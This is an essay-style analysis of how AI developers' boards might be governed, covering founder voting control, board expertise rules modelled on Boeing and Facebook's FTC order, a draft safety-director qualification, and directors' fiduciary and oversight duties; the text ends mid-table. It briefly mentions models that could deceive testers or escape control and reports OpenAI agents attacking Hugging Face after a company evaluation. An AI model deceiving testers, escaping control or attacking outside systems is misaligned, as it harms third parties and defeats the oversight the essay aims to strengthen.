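Investors have little financial reason to resist shares with extra votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. In the three years after listing, those with dual-class shares did roughly 19 percentage points better than similar stocks, and those with a single class did 2.4 points worse. This doesn't show that extra votes improve performance, because founders can probably demand them most easily when investors already expect the company to do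 well. But an investor who insists on equal votes may miss some very profitable deals.

The offering is a poor time to make demands. SpaceX sought up to $75 billion from investors. A safety-minded fund that offered $1 billion in exchange for a reserved board seat would have supplied little more than 1% of the money, and SpaceX could have sold the shares to someone who asked for nothing. A fund that wants such a condition has to make its offer years earlier, when the company is small enough for one investor to matter.

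### Protection from the market and from everyone else

The best safety argument for founder control is that it protects a founder who makes a cautious but expensive decision. Suppose Zuckerberg postponed a model because of a worrying test, and Meta's value fell by $100 billion. He would lose about $13.5 billion, but no hedge fund could run a campaign to replace him, and nobody could buy the company without his agreement. A chief executive at Microsoft who made the same decision might soon have to defend it in a contested board election. Meta's board argues more generally that the structure lets directors and managers "focus on the long term".

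Extra votes protect a reckless founder just as well as a cautious one. If Zuckerberg released the model despite the test, the other shareholders would bear 86.5% of any fall in Meta's value and could not stop him. The public, which has no votes, would bear most of the damage from a catastrophe. Fortune (2026) quotes SpaceX's warning that Musk can control the "election of all our directors", including any who might tell him to stop.

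Whether founder control improves safety depends on whether the founder is more cautious than the other shareholders would be, and this can change. He may become less cautious out of frustration after a rival overtakes him, or more cautious after an accident. If his judgment gets worse, the other shareholders can sell their shares or sue, but they can't replace him as they might at a company with ordinary voting.

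Founder control also doesn't remove the pressure to hurry that comes from competitors and from researchers who want to work at the company with the best models, which probably matters more than pressure from shareholders. A founder with 60% or 80% of the votes still feels this pressure, and may feel it more strongly than an investor who owns shares in all the competing companies. Founder control therefore only partly protects safety from commercial pressure, while making the founder almost impossible to replace.

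The argument from caution would be more convincing if the founders who make it also gave up a little power. A founder who reserved one board seat for a safety director he couldn't remove would still be free to ignore the stock market, and at least one director could disagree with him without losing her job.

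## Rules that require expertise on the board

A founder who reserves a board seat for a safety director could still give it to a friend who once ran a chatbot company, unless a written rule sets out who qualifies. By default, Delaware law requires a director to be a human being, but not to own shares or know anything about the business. Section 141(b) of the state's corporation law lets a company add its own qualifications, and courts, regulators, stock exchanges and legislatures have sometimes added theirs.

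A rule requiring expertise on the board narrows the choice of directors but doesn't change who elects them. If Meta adopted one, Mark Zuckerberg's votes would still decide the election, but he would have fewer people to choose from.

### Where to put the rule

An expertise rule can appear in seven places, listed here roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Where the rule is | Who adopts it | Who enforces it | Who can repeal it |
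|---|---|---|---|
| Committee charter or governance principles | The board | Mainly the board | The board |
| Bylaws | Shareholders, and usually the board | Shareholders or directors, in court | Shareholders, and usually the board |
| Company charter | The board and shareholders | Shareholders or directors, in court | The board and shareholders together |
| Settlement of a lawsuit | The company and the people who sued, with a court's approval | The court | Nobody alone, but it usually expires |
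| Consent order | The company and a government agency | The agency, through the courts | The agency or a court |
| Listing rule | A stock exchange, with the SEC's approval | The exchange | The exchange, with the SEC's approval |
| Statute | A legislature | A regulator or the courts | The legislature |

The order is only approximate. A settlement may lapse after four years, while a qualification in the company's charter lasts until somebody amends it.

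A committee charter is the board's written instructions to one of its committees, and is separate from the charter that the company files with the state. Boeing's *Governance & Public Policy Committee Charter* (2026) lets the board remove members of that committee at any time. If a safety committee's charter had the same term, the board could remove the committee's only expert the same day she opposed a release. It could also delete the expertise requirement before choosing her successor.

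Shareholders can adopt a bylaw without the board's approval, but at most listed companies the directors could repeal it soon after the vote, though shareholders could challenge the repeal in court.

The company's charter is a safer place for these rules, and Delaware's courts have accepted detailed qualifications in charters. In *Stroud v. Grace* (1992), the state's supreme court upheld charter terms at the textile company Milliken that reserved some board seats for people with substantial experience of running large organisations. If shareholders elect somebody who doesn't meet a valid qualification, any shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to declare the election invalid.

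### Financial experts and risk experts

The best-known expertise rule followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In Section 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress directed the SEC to make listed companies disclose whether their audit committee includes a financial expert and, if it doesn't, explain why. Fan and Nguyen cite this as a precedent for requiring AI safety experts, but Section 407 requires only disclosure. The mandate to have financial expertise comes from the stock exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange requires at least one member of the audit committee to have accounting or related financial management expertise, and Nasdaq has a similar rule.

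The SEC's definition of a financial expert is a useful model for an AI rule. The expert must understand accounting principles, internal controls and the work of an audit committee, and be able to assess how the principles apply to estimates and reserves. The expert also needs experience of preparing, auditing, analysing or evaluating accounts about as complex as the company's own. An AI rule could similarly require experience with systems about as complex as the company's, so that a director who had tested only simple image classifiers wouldn't count as an expert on a model that can write its own software.

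But the SEC also accepts people who have actively supervised others doing this work. A chief executive can qualify because the finance department reported to her. An equivalent rule for AI would qualify almost anyone who had run an AI company, because the safety team would have reported to them, even if they had ignored everything it wrote.

The SEC added that naming somebody as the financial expert doesn't increase that person's legal duties or liability. An AI rule would need a similar assurance, or many suitable people would refuse the job.

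Large banks have a stricter rule, which they can't satisfy by explaining why they lack an expert. Regulation YY, which the Federal Reserve adopted under the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis, applies to bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. Their boards must have a risk committee with an independent chair and at least one member who has experience identifying, assessing and managing risks at large, complex financial firms. Federal Reserve examiners inspect these banks regularly, so they can ask what the expert's experience consists of. No US regulator examines AI developers in this way, so a similar rule without examiners would depend heavily on the developers' honesty.

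In 2022 the SEC proposed extending such rules to cybersecurity by requiring companies to disclose which of their directors had expertise in it. It dropped the idea in 2023, partly because commenters persuaded it that directors with broad experience of managing risk can often oversee specialists without being specialists.

AI developers would surely use the same argument, but it is weaker for them. A generalist overseeing cybersecurity can ask whether the company follows established standards and what the outside auditors found. There is much less agreement on how to test a model for deception or for help with biological weapons. If the managers say a test was adequate, a generalist has little to check that claim against.

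### The safety seat at Boeing

Boeing accepted a rule requiring expertise on its board after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Pension funds from New York State and Colorado sued the directors on the company's behalf. According to The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021), the funds alleged that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warning signs before the second. After the judge, Morgan Zurn, refused to dismiss the case, the two sides settled for $237.5 million, all paid by the directors' insurers.

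Boeing also promised to add a director with safety-related expertise and to keep at least three such directors on the board. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022), the funds' lawyer told Zurn that two directors already had the necessary background, so Boeing had to find only one more.

The requirement was also broad. Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a summary by one of the law firms that represented the funds, quotes it as "knowledge, experience and/or expertise with aviation/aerospace, engineering and/or product safety oversight". Knowledge of any one of these fields is enough, so an engineer who had spent their career designing bridges would qualify.

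In December 2025 Boeing elected Bradley Tilden, a former chief executive of Alaska Air Group, to its board and put him on its Aerospace Safety Committee (Boeing, 2025). In the announcement, Boeing praised his "distinct customer perspective" and his three decades in aviation. It didn't say whether he counted as one of the three, but the wording would allow it. Tilden may well have been a sensible choice, since someone who ran an airline has good reasons to want safe aircraft, but the wording would also have allowed the airline's head of marketing.

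Walter Ryan, a shareholder who owned about $6 million of Boeing stock, had asked for a much narrower requirement that the board include a pilot certified to fly the company's most advanced aircraft. His lawyer argued that people testing the 737 MAX and flying it in simulators had noticed the fault, but that the board had no connection with anyone who had that experience. Zurn rejected the request because it wasn't clear that a pilot would be more suitable than the experts the settlement required. Ryan had still found a real weakness, because a director with general knowledge of aviation may never hear what the test pilots know. AI developers may have the same problem if their directors have general knowledge of AI but never hear from the people who test the models.

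To help address this, the settlement required Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer to report to the full board at least twice a year, and it created an ombudsperson to whom employees could take safety concerns in confidence. A company that only reserved a board seat for an expert would leave that director dependent on what the chief executive chose to share.

Zurn also wanted to know where the promises would be written down. Boeing's promise to permanently separate the jobs of chief executive and chair went in its bylaws. But the expertise rule went in its governance principles, which the funds' lawyers understood the board could amend alone. Boeing's *Corporate Governance Principles* (2019), which predates the settlement, let the board modify the principles at its discretion.

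The court order made up for this for a time. Boeing had to keep the expertise rule for at least four years, and under the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order and Final Judgment* (2022), the court retained authority over how the parties carried out the settlement. The parties could adjust the terms without returning to court if the changes were not materially inconsistent with the order. The four years probably ended in the spring of 2026. Boeing's *Corporate Governance Principles* still contained the requirement that July, but by then the directors could presumably delete it by an ordinary vote.

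The New York fund that helped lead the case owned only about 0.2% of Boeing, so a shareholder can win a rule like this with a small stake, but it needs a very strong case. Boeing had lost more than $20 billion, and the funds had obtained internal documents about what the board knew. They still needed the company's agreement, because winning at trial would have brought money but no new rules about the board. A foundation that owned shares in an AI developer could use this route only after something had gone badly wrong.

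### Facebook's privacy committee

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, paid more attention to who would choose the directors. In 2019 it accused Facebook, now Meta, of breaking an earlier order on privacy. Facebook settled by agreeing to pay $5 billion and to follow a new set of conditions, called a consent order, for 20 years.

Facebook had to create a board committee on privacy with only independent directors as members. A separate committee of independent directors would choose the members, and the FTC announced that only a supermajority of the board could dismiss them. The privacy committee also had to approve the company's privacy compliance officers, whom neither Zuckerberg nor his staff could remove. Zuckerberg had to certify every quarter that Facebook was complying, and he risked personal penalties for knowingly making a false certification.

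The expertise requirement in Facebook's order was much weaker than its independence requirement. Members had to be able to understand privacy policies and compliance programmes, and to have any other relevant experience they reasonably needed for the job. Most competent lawyers could meet that standard. Boeing's settlement, by contrast, was better on expertise than on independence.

The protection against removal makes it hard for Zuckerberg to dismiss a committee member mid-term, but he can still decline to re-elect her at Facebook's annual director election, where he casts most of the votes. Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it did little to change the business model that had led to the violations.

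A safety version of this order would work best if it also protected members at election time, for example by guaranteeing them a fixed term of several years. It would still depend on the FTC finding a violation of consumer law, and on the company preferring to settle rather than go to trial.

### Directors whom the government approves

In each of these precedents, the company decides whether its own director is qualified. When an American company with a foreign owner wants classified contracts, however, the Defense Department may require it to appoint outside directors who are US citizens, can hold a security clearance and have no previous ties to the company or its owner. The owner proposes the candidates and the government approves them. These directors sit on a board committee that keeps classified information from the owner, and under one common form of agreement they must outnumber the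 owner's representatives. A company that breaks the agreement can lose its clearance and the contracts that depend on it. The federal committee that reviews foreign takeovers sometimes asks for similar directors.

The government could require AI developers that want large government contracts to have on their boards a safety director it has approved. This would work at founder-controlled companies, where a shareholder campaign cannot force such an appointment. It would also stop a board from declaring its favourite candidate an expert.

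The drawback is that officials would approve people who suited their own aims. Almost every administration wants to keep secrets from foreigners, but some would not want to slow down a model that the Defense Department is waiting for. An official who wanted the model quickly could reject every candidate likely to delay it.

### What AI rules require so far

Fan and Nguyen make the most ambitious proposal. They want states to amend their corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a board committee on AI safety, with three independent directors who are all experts in the subject. The members could come from universities, AI laboratories or elsewhere in the private sector. The committee would keep up with the risks with help from in-house and outside specialists, recommend a system of safety rules to the full board, and require regular audits.

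The proposal would put expertise on the board, but finding the experts would be difficult. Twenty start-ups would need 60 of them, each independent of the company they oversaw. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the NVCA, the venture investors' trade body, publish a list of researchers willing to serve, but investors would then keep the list of people meant to restrain the companies they fund. The proposal is also aimed at start-ups, although Google and Meta build some of the most capable models. It leaves the choice of experts to whoever already elects the board.

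The White House accord of September 29, 2026 covers some of the largest companies but is much less demanding. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its promise that each company will "designate an independent committee of the board of directors". The committee is to oversee the company's safety controls, receive reports from internal teams and outside evaluators, and make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

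That clause doesn't require the committee's members to have any expertise, and it doesn't define "independent". A company could probably comply by adding a few lines to its audit committee's instructions. OpenAI already had a safety committee, and Meta's audit and privacy committee already handled some generative AI risks. If none of the members can tell a good test from a bad one, they will have to trust the evaluators' reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor.

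The companies could improve on this without a new law. They agreed to meet and develop shared standards, which might include a qualification for at least one member of each committee. They also accepted that it might make sense to turn the accord's steps into law later. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a new federal "Super Intelligence Force" will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. Anyone who wants an expertise rule in federal law should probably make the case before then.

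California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all concentrate on written safety plans, and none requires a developer to have a director with expertise in AI safety. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the internal governance practices that will put it into effect. The EU code asks companies to make somebody responsible for overseeing the most serious risks, and a board committee can fill that role.

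A developer could still use these rules to make a promise about its board harder to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a company wrote into its framework that one director would always have experience of testing advanced models, it might be fined for leaving the seat empty. But $1 million is very little to a company worth hundreds of billions, and the company can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had already weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. The median company scored 20% on the paper's scale for the governance parts of the frameworks.

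### Drafting a qualification

A good clause has to describe the experience that matters closely enough to exclude people who lack it. It might read as follows:

> At least one director must have spent three of the past eight years designing, running or critically reviewing tests of advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or tests of the safeguards against them. The director may have done this work at a university, a company, a government body or an independent organisation, and needs no particular degree. Managing people who did the work is not enough. Apart from directors' fees, the director must not have received any payment or research funding from the company in the past three years. The board must publish its reasons for deciding that the director qualifies. If no director qualifies, the board must find one within 120 days, and must not release a more capable model until it does.

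Suppose three people want the seat. The first is an entrepreneur who built and sold a company that makes chatbots for online shops. The second left university without a degree and has spent five years at a government institute testing whether new models will help with cyberattacks. The third is a professor with a doctorate and fifteen years of papers on AI alignment, many of them careful criticisms of companies' safety tests. She also believes that companies should release models quickly and fix problems as they appear.

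A loose alternative to the draft, adapted from Boeing's rule, requires knowledge, experience or expertise in AI, engineering or product safety. A strict alternative requires a doctorate in machine learning and ten years of published research on alignment.

| Candidate | Loose version | Strict version | Draft clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneur | Qualifies | Doesn't qualify | Doesn't qualify |
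| Tester | Qualifies | Doesn't qualify | Qualifies |
| Professor | Qualifies | Qualifies | Qualifies |

The loose version would let a founder appoint the entrepreneur and claim to have a safety expert. The strict version would exclude the tester, probably the best of the three, and leave the company with the professor.

The draft clause also lets the professor in, and better wording wouldn't solve this. A company could require directors to be seriously concerned about catastrophic risk, but anyone who wanted the job would claim to be. The requirement might also exclude honest doubters who would change their minds after seeing a bad test result. Whoever chooses the director has to judge motivation, so the clause is most useful to a trust or foundation that already wants a cautious board, whereas a founder in a hurry would pick the professor.

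The draft clause would also exclude some good candidates, such as a nuclear inspector who has ordered reactors to close despite furious operators but has never tested an AI system. Her temperament would suit the board, which is a reason to apply the clause to one seat and leave the others open to people like her. The rule on payments excludes former employees for three years, although they know the company's models best, and academics whose laboratories depend on the company for funding. A company that can't fill the seat might shorten the three years, but it should keep the ban on current funding.

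The final sentence bans releasing models while the seat is empty. Without that ban, directors who disliked the rule could leave the seat empty and carry on. A bylaw that dictates a business decision might be invalid, so the ban belongs in the company's charter.

### Letting employees choose

Letting employees elect directors would avoid the need to define expertise. In Germany, workers at companies with more than 2,000 employees elect half of the supervisory board, though the chair, who normally represents shareholders, can break ties. At an AI developer, the voters would include the researchers who ran the safety tests, who would know which colleagues understood the results and which tests the company had rushed. A Delaware company could give its staff a special class of shares with the right to elect a director.

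Employees have their own reasons to want a fast release. Many own shares, and most of OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman against the board in 2023. A director who also works for the company has a manager who can hold up a promotion. Staff would probably choose someone who understood the models, but that person might be less willing to stop a release than an outsider with the same knowledge. A director chosen by staff would make more sense alongside an independent expert than in place of one.

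### What courts allow governments and exchanges to require

A company can adopt almost any reasonable qualification for its own directors, but a government or exchange that imposes one should expect a lawsuit. Recent challenges to board diversity rules show what the arguments would be.

In 2021 the SEC approved a Nasdaq rule that required most listed companies to have at least two directors from groups under-represented on boards, or explain why they didn't. In December 2024 the full Fifth Circuit appeals court struck down the approval, nine to eight. The majority held that the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 is mainly about protecting investors and markets from abuses such as fraud and manipulation, and that the SEC hadn't tied the diversity rule to those aims. The majority also thought that a rule of such political importance needed clearer permission from Congress.

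This objection could defeat an AI expertise rule too. A financial expert on the audit committee helps prevent accounting fraud, which is plainly within the Act's purposes, whereas a safety expert would mostly protect people who own no shares in the company. Letting companies explain why they have no such expert, instead of appointing one, might not help, since Nasdaq's rule also allowed explanations. An exchange would have a better chance if it argued that developers make safety claims about their models to investors, who need to know whether any director can check those claims.

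The SEC would find it even harder to impose the rule itself. In 1990 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down an SEC rule on shareholder voting rights because Congress hadn't given the agency general power over how companies govern themselves.

California's board quotas failed for another reason. A 2018 law required listed companies headquartered in the state to appoint women, and a 2020 law required them to appoint members of under-represented communities. Judges in Los Angeles struck down both in 2022 for violating the state constitution's guarantee of equal treatment, and a federal judge ruled against the second in 2023. An expertise rule should easily survive this kind of challenge. Courts are very suspicious of laws that classify people by race or sex, but states need only a rational reason to require qualifications, as they have long done for doctors and engineers.

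The cases did not settle the harder question of whether California can set qualifications for directors of companies incorporated in other states. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the state where a company is incorporated governs the relations between its directors and shareholders, wherever its offices are. In 2005 the Delaware Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in refusing to apply a California law on shareholder voting to a Delaware company. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, but both are Delaware corporations, so they could argue that California cannot set qualifications for their directors.

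California could avoid the argument by regulating the models instead of the boards. For example, it could require a qualified person with no financial interest in the company to sign a safety report before the company released a model in the state. That person would have expertise and some independence, but no vote on the board. The state can also negotiate, as its attorney general did over OpenAI's restructuring.

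Delaware could impose an expertise rule on most of the large developers, but they could reincorporate in another state, as SpaceX did. At a founder-controlled company, the founder's votes may be enough to approve the move. Delaware depends heavily on taxes and fees from companies incorporated there, so its legislators have little reason to be the first to adopt such a rule.

Congress faces the fewest legal obstacles. Federal law overrides state corporate law, as it did with audit committees and bank boards, and a statute would provide the authority that the Fifth Circuit found missing. It could also cover private companies, which listing rules don't. But if Congress required only expertise, founders and investors would still choose which expert to appoint and could replace one who voted against them. A better statute would copy the appointment and removal rules from Facebook's order and add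 a fixed term, so that a controlling founder couldn't replace the director at the next annual meeting.

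## Legal duties of nominated directors and restrictions on those who nominate them

A safety director who reaches a board by any of these routes can't simply vote as the shareholder who nominated her would like, because she owes the same duties to the company and its shareholders as every other director. The nominating shareholder faces restrictions too. A foundation that only collects dividends can ignore most federal rules on ownership and mergers, but once it tries to place someone on a board, it may have to publish its plans or notify a regulator before it buys more shares.

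### Whom a nominated director serves

Delaware directors owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company ahead of themselves and anyone else they serve. *The Venture Capital Board Member's Survival Guide* (Bochner and Simmerman, 2016) calls a venture fund's partners "dual fiduciaries" when they sit on a start-up's board, because they also owe duties to the fund. Simmerman later helped design Anthropic's trust. A CLS Blue Sky Blog article on the Trados case quotes the principle that there is "no dilution" of loyalty when a director answers to two bodies.

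Venture investors in Trados, a translation software company, had put their own people on its board. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Trados Inc. Shareholder Litigation* (2013), these directors began looking for a buyer in 2004, and a competitor bought the company the next year for $60 million. The preferred shareholders, mainly the venture funds, had a right to the first $57.9 million. The board had also promised the managers a bonus for achieving a sale, and the bonus took $7.8 million of the price. The preferred shareholders received the remaining $52.2 million, and the common shareholders got nothing. Without the bonus, the common shareholders would have received $2.1 million.

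A holder of common shares sued. The court found that the directors had hardly considered the common shareholders and had not dealt with them fairly. The directors still owed no damages, because the common shares had been worth nothing before the sale either.

The Trados directors favoured investors who wanted their money out. A safety director might instead favour a foundation that wants caution, but she owes the same duty they did. The foundation can tell her what it thinks about a release, but it shouldn't make her promise to vote a certain way. Foley & Lardner's *Venture Capital Firms and Their Portfolio Company Directors Face Risk of Liability* (2018) warns that shareholders may sue a fund for "aiding and abetting" its director's breach of duty. An email from the foundation saying "vote no, whatever the tests show" would give shareholders useful evidence against both the director and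 the foundation.

A foundation that nominates a director and also owns shares in a rival developer creates a worse problem, because a delay at one company may make its shares in the other more valuable. The nomination alone wouldn't give the director a conflict of interest, but if she works for the foundation, or it pays for her research, a court could decide that the relationship would impair her judgment.

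### A vote to delay a profitable model

Suppose a board is deciding whether to release a model now or spend six more months testing it. The delay would cost the company $400 million in profit. The safety director thinks an immediate release carries a 2% chance of a serious accident, and that the extra testing would remove nearly all of that risk.

Suppose a delay would cost an AI company $400 million and remove a 2% risk of an accident. If the accident would cost the company $30 billion in damages, lost customers and new regulation, the expected loss is $600 million, so the delay is good for shareholders. But if most victims could never prove what had harmed them, the accident might cost the company only $10 billion. The expected loss would then be $200 million, half the cost of the delay. The accident might do $100 billion of damage to everybody else, an expected loss of $2 billion.

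At an ordinary Delaware corporation, the director can easily justify a delay in the $30 billion case. Directors may prefer long-term value to this year's profit, and Foley & Lardner note that a board has no duty to maximise the current market value. Courts also apply the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A shareholder who sued over the delay would have to show something like a conflict of interest, gross negligence or bad faith, and the judge wouldn't recalculate the 2%.

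The $10 billion case is harder, because she can't lawfully vote for the delay on the ground that the public matters more than the shareholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the two men who controlled the classified advertising site Craigslist had adopted a takeover defence against eBay, a minority shareholder, saying they were protecting the site's culture of public service. The Court of Chancery struck the defence down, holding that directors of a for-profit company can't openly pursue a policy of not maximising its value for shareholders.

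Nobody knows whether an accident would cost the company $10 billion or $30 billion, and the law protects a director who honestly believes the higher figure. She should give her reasons and make sure the minutes record them. But if she thinks the delay would leave the company worse off, voting for it is improper however she justifies it.

In a PBC, she can count the $2 billion directly. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a director who balances the competing interests satisfies her fiduciary duties if her decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

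| | Ordinary Delaware corporation | PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | Counts if it affects the company's value | Counts in its own right |
| Voting for the delay in the $30 billion case | Lawful | Lawful |
| Voting for the delay in the $10 billion case | Lawful only if the director honestly expects the company to benefit | Lawful |
| Voting to release in either case | Usually lawful | Usually lawful |

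The last row shows the weakness of the PBC as a safety measure. Directors who want to release the model can say that they weighed the public's interest and found the benefits greater, and a court will probably accept it. Holding shares in the company doesn't by itself give them a conflict of interest. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the interests hasn't acted disloyally or in bad faith. This matters because many Delaware charters excuse directors from paying damages for mere carelessness. The attorneys general's terms for OpenAI are stricter, and a director there deciding on the same release would have to ignore the $400 million.

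Anthropic warns investors in its draft prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. NDTV Profit reports a further warning that Anthropic might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus still understates how much the company would give up for safety. If he is right, investors might be angrier with the directors after an expensive delay, but the warnings would help the directors in court.

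### Who can enforce a PBC's balancing duty

Shareholders can pool their holdings to reach the 2% they need to sue over the balancing duty. At OpenAI's reported value of $852 billion, 2% would be worth about $17 billion, so only a few very large investors could bring a case. Once a company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough. The Standard reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was expected to be valued at $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, 2% would be worth $30 billion, which is 15,000 times the $2 million threshold for a listed company.

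After a listing, a small group of shareholders could therefore take Anthropic's board to court, whether they were safety-minded or wanted faster releases. Either way, they would face the same test, which is lenient to the board. A suit would be more useful against a board that hadn't considered the public at all than against one that had considered it and chosen profit.

A PBC must also report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years. The report has to give the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts about the results, and an assessment. It needn't be public unless the charter or bylaws require it. A safety director could ask for a bylaw requiring annual publication and certification by an outside body. The statute expressly permits both. The company would then have to describe its progress on safety in terms that outsiders could check.

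### What a board has to find out

The safety director can vote on a dangerous test result only if she is told about it. Delaware law makes directors partly responsible for getting such information. The Caremark doctrine is named after a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after federal authorities investigated its payments to doctors for referring patients. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement of the shareholders' lawsuit and wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them the information they need.

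The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors may be personally liable if they:

- make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting and controlling important risks, or
- set one up and then consciously ignore it or the warnings it produces.

Either failure is a breach of loyalty, so the charter can't excuse the directors from paying damages. But shareholders have to prove bad faith, which is much harder than proving that a board did its job badly. Allen called this possibly the hardest kind of claim to win in corporate law.

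Shareholders had more success in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. The company recalled all its products, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workers. Managers had received reports of listeria in the plants, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to pass on such reports. Blue Bell argued that it had complied with food regulations and that managers kept the board informed about operations generally. The Delaware Supreme Court let the lawsuit proceed because neither fact showed that the directors themselves were monitoring food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made only food.

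The Boeing ruling of 2021 applied this reasoning to complicated technology. At that stage of a case, judges assume that the plaintiffs' well-supported allegations are true. On that basis, Vice Chancellor Zurn found that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety and that the audit committee had focused on financial risk. The directors received occasional reports from managers but had not required any on safety. After the first crash, they treated it largely as a public relations problem and accepted the managers' assurances about the aircraft. A federal regulator certified Boeing's aircraft, but this didn't relieve the board of its own duty.

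For an AI developer, the equivalent of listeria would be evidence that a model can help with biological weapons, deceive its testers or escape their control. A board that took these rulings seriously would make one committee responsible for such risks, discuss them at fixed intervals, and tell managers in writing which test results and incidents they must report and how quickly. At OpenAI, staff linked suspicious activity to a company evaluation in June 2026, weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. A shareholder bringing a claim would want to know whether any rule required the staff to tell the directors, and whether anyone had told them.

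The doctrine fits AI developers less well than ice cream makers or aircraft manufacturers, which have to follow detailed safety laws. Successful oversight claims usually involve a company that broke the law, and an AI developer might cause a disaster without violating any specific safety statute. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market, because misjudging a business risk isn't the same as tolerating illegal conduct.

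California's SB 53 narrows this gap by penalising large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks. A board that never checked whether the company was following its framework would look rather like Blue Bell's, but one that checked regularly and was too easily satisfied would probably not be liable.

A safety director can still use the doctrine to persuade colleagues who don't share her worries about AI but may care about being sued personally. She can point out that a written reporting system protects them as well as the public. Her own expertise may also expose her to liability. In the *Emerging Communications* case (2004), the Court of Chancery held a director liable for approving an unfair buyout partly because, with his financial expertise, he should have known that the price was too low. A safety expert who reads an alarming test report and does nothing may likewise find it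 hard to claim that she didn't understand it.

### What a director may tell the nominating holder

A director who learns something worrying may want to tell the foundation that nominated her. Whether she can do so depends largely on how she got her seat.

The leading recent case concerns Illumina, a gene-sequencing company that bought the cancer-test developer GRAIL while European regulators were still reviewing the deal. The regulators fined Illumina €432 million for doing so. Funds controlled by the investor Carl Icahn owned about 1.4% of Illumina and ran three candidates for its board in 2023. One of them, Andrew Teno, who worked for another Icahn company, won a seat. He passed confidential board papers and legal advice to Icahn, whose funds used them to sue Illumina's directors.

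Vice Chancellor Fioravanti (2024), in *Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al*, struck the confidential material from the complaint. He explained that a director may generally share such information with a shareholder in two situations:

- The shareholder has a right to designate the director, either by contract or through its voting power.
- The director controls the shareholder or owes it fiduciary duties, as a fund's managing partner does.

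Teno met neither condition, because Icahn had nominated him but the other shareholders had elected him. Teno had also agreed to a code of conduct that banned him from sharing confidential information.

The first situation rests on what the company should have expected when it granted the seat, and the second on the fact that a fund manager can't forget what she learned at a board meeting that morning. Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Chancery Court Rules Director and Funds He Represented Were Joint Clients* (2023) describes a case in which Vice Chancellor Laster found "an implicit expectation that the director can share information with the investor". However, California Corporate & Securities Law's *Must Designated Directors Keep A Secret?* (2013) points to an earlier opinion by Allen that seems to conflict with Laster's approach.

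A foundation with a designation right at a private developer could therefore usually hear from its director about a failed safety test. Anthropic's trust should be in the same position because it elects its directors through its own share. A separate agreement also lets the trustees request information from the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Anthropic can refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they already have the same information as the company's other directors.

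But a foundation that wins a contested election at Amazon is in Icahn's position. If its director learns that the company is hiding a serious risk, she will have to deal with it within the board unless the company lets her disclose it. The foundation could ask for that permission in a settlement. Weinstein, Richter and de Wied, in *The Limits on Sharing Confidential Information with Activists*, note that activists' settlements often give them a right to "designate nominees", which doesn't fit clearly into either of the two categories. A clear clause on sharing information would be better than relying on that phrase.

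Even when a director can lawfully share information with the foundation, the foundation can't publish it. If the information would affect the company's share price, the foundation generally can't trade the shares until the company has made the information public.

Other directors can also restrict what the safety director herself sees. She normally has access to everything the board receives, including legal advice, but the board can openly set up a committee without her, and that committee can keep its lawyers' advice confidential. The board can also withhold legal advice from her once she and the company are clearly in conflict, or if she agreed in advance to limits on her access. When negotiating her appointment, she should refuse any limit on access to test results and ask for a place on the committee that reviews them.

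### Rules that apply to the nominating holder

Federal law treats a shareholder who wants to influence a company differently from one who only wants a return. The main thresholds are these.

| Rule | Stake | What triggers it | What the holder must do |
|---|---|---|---|
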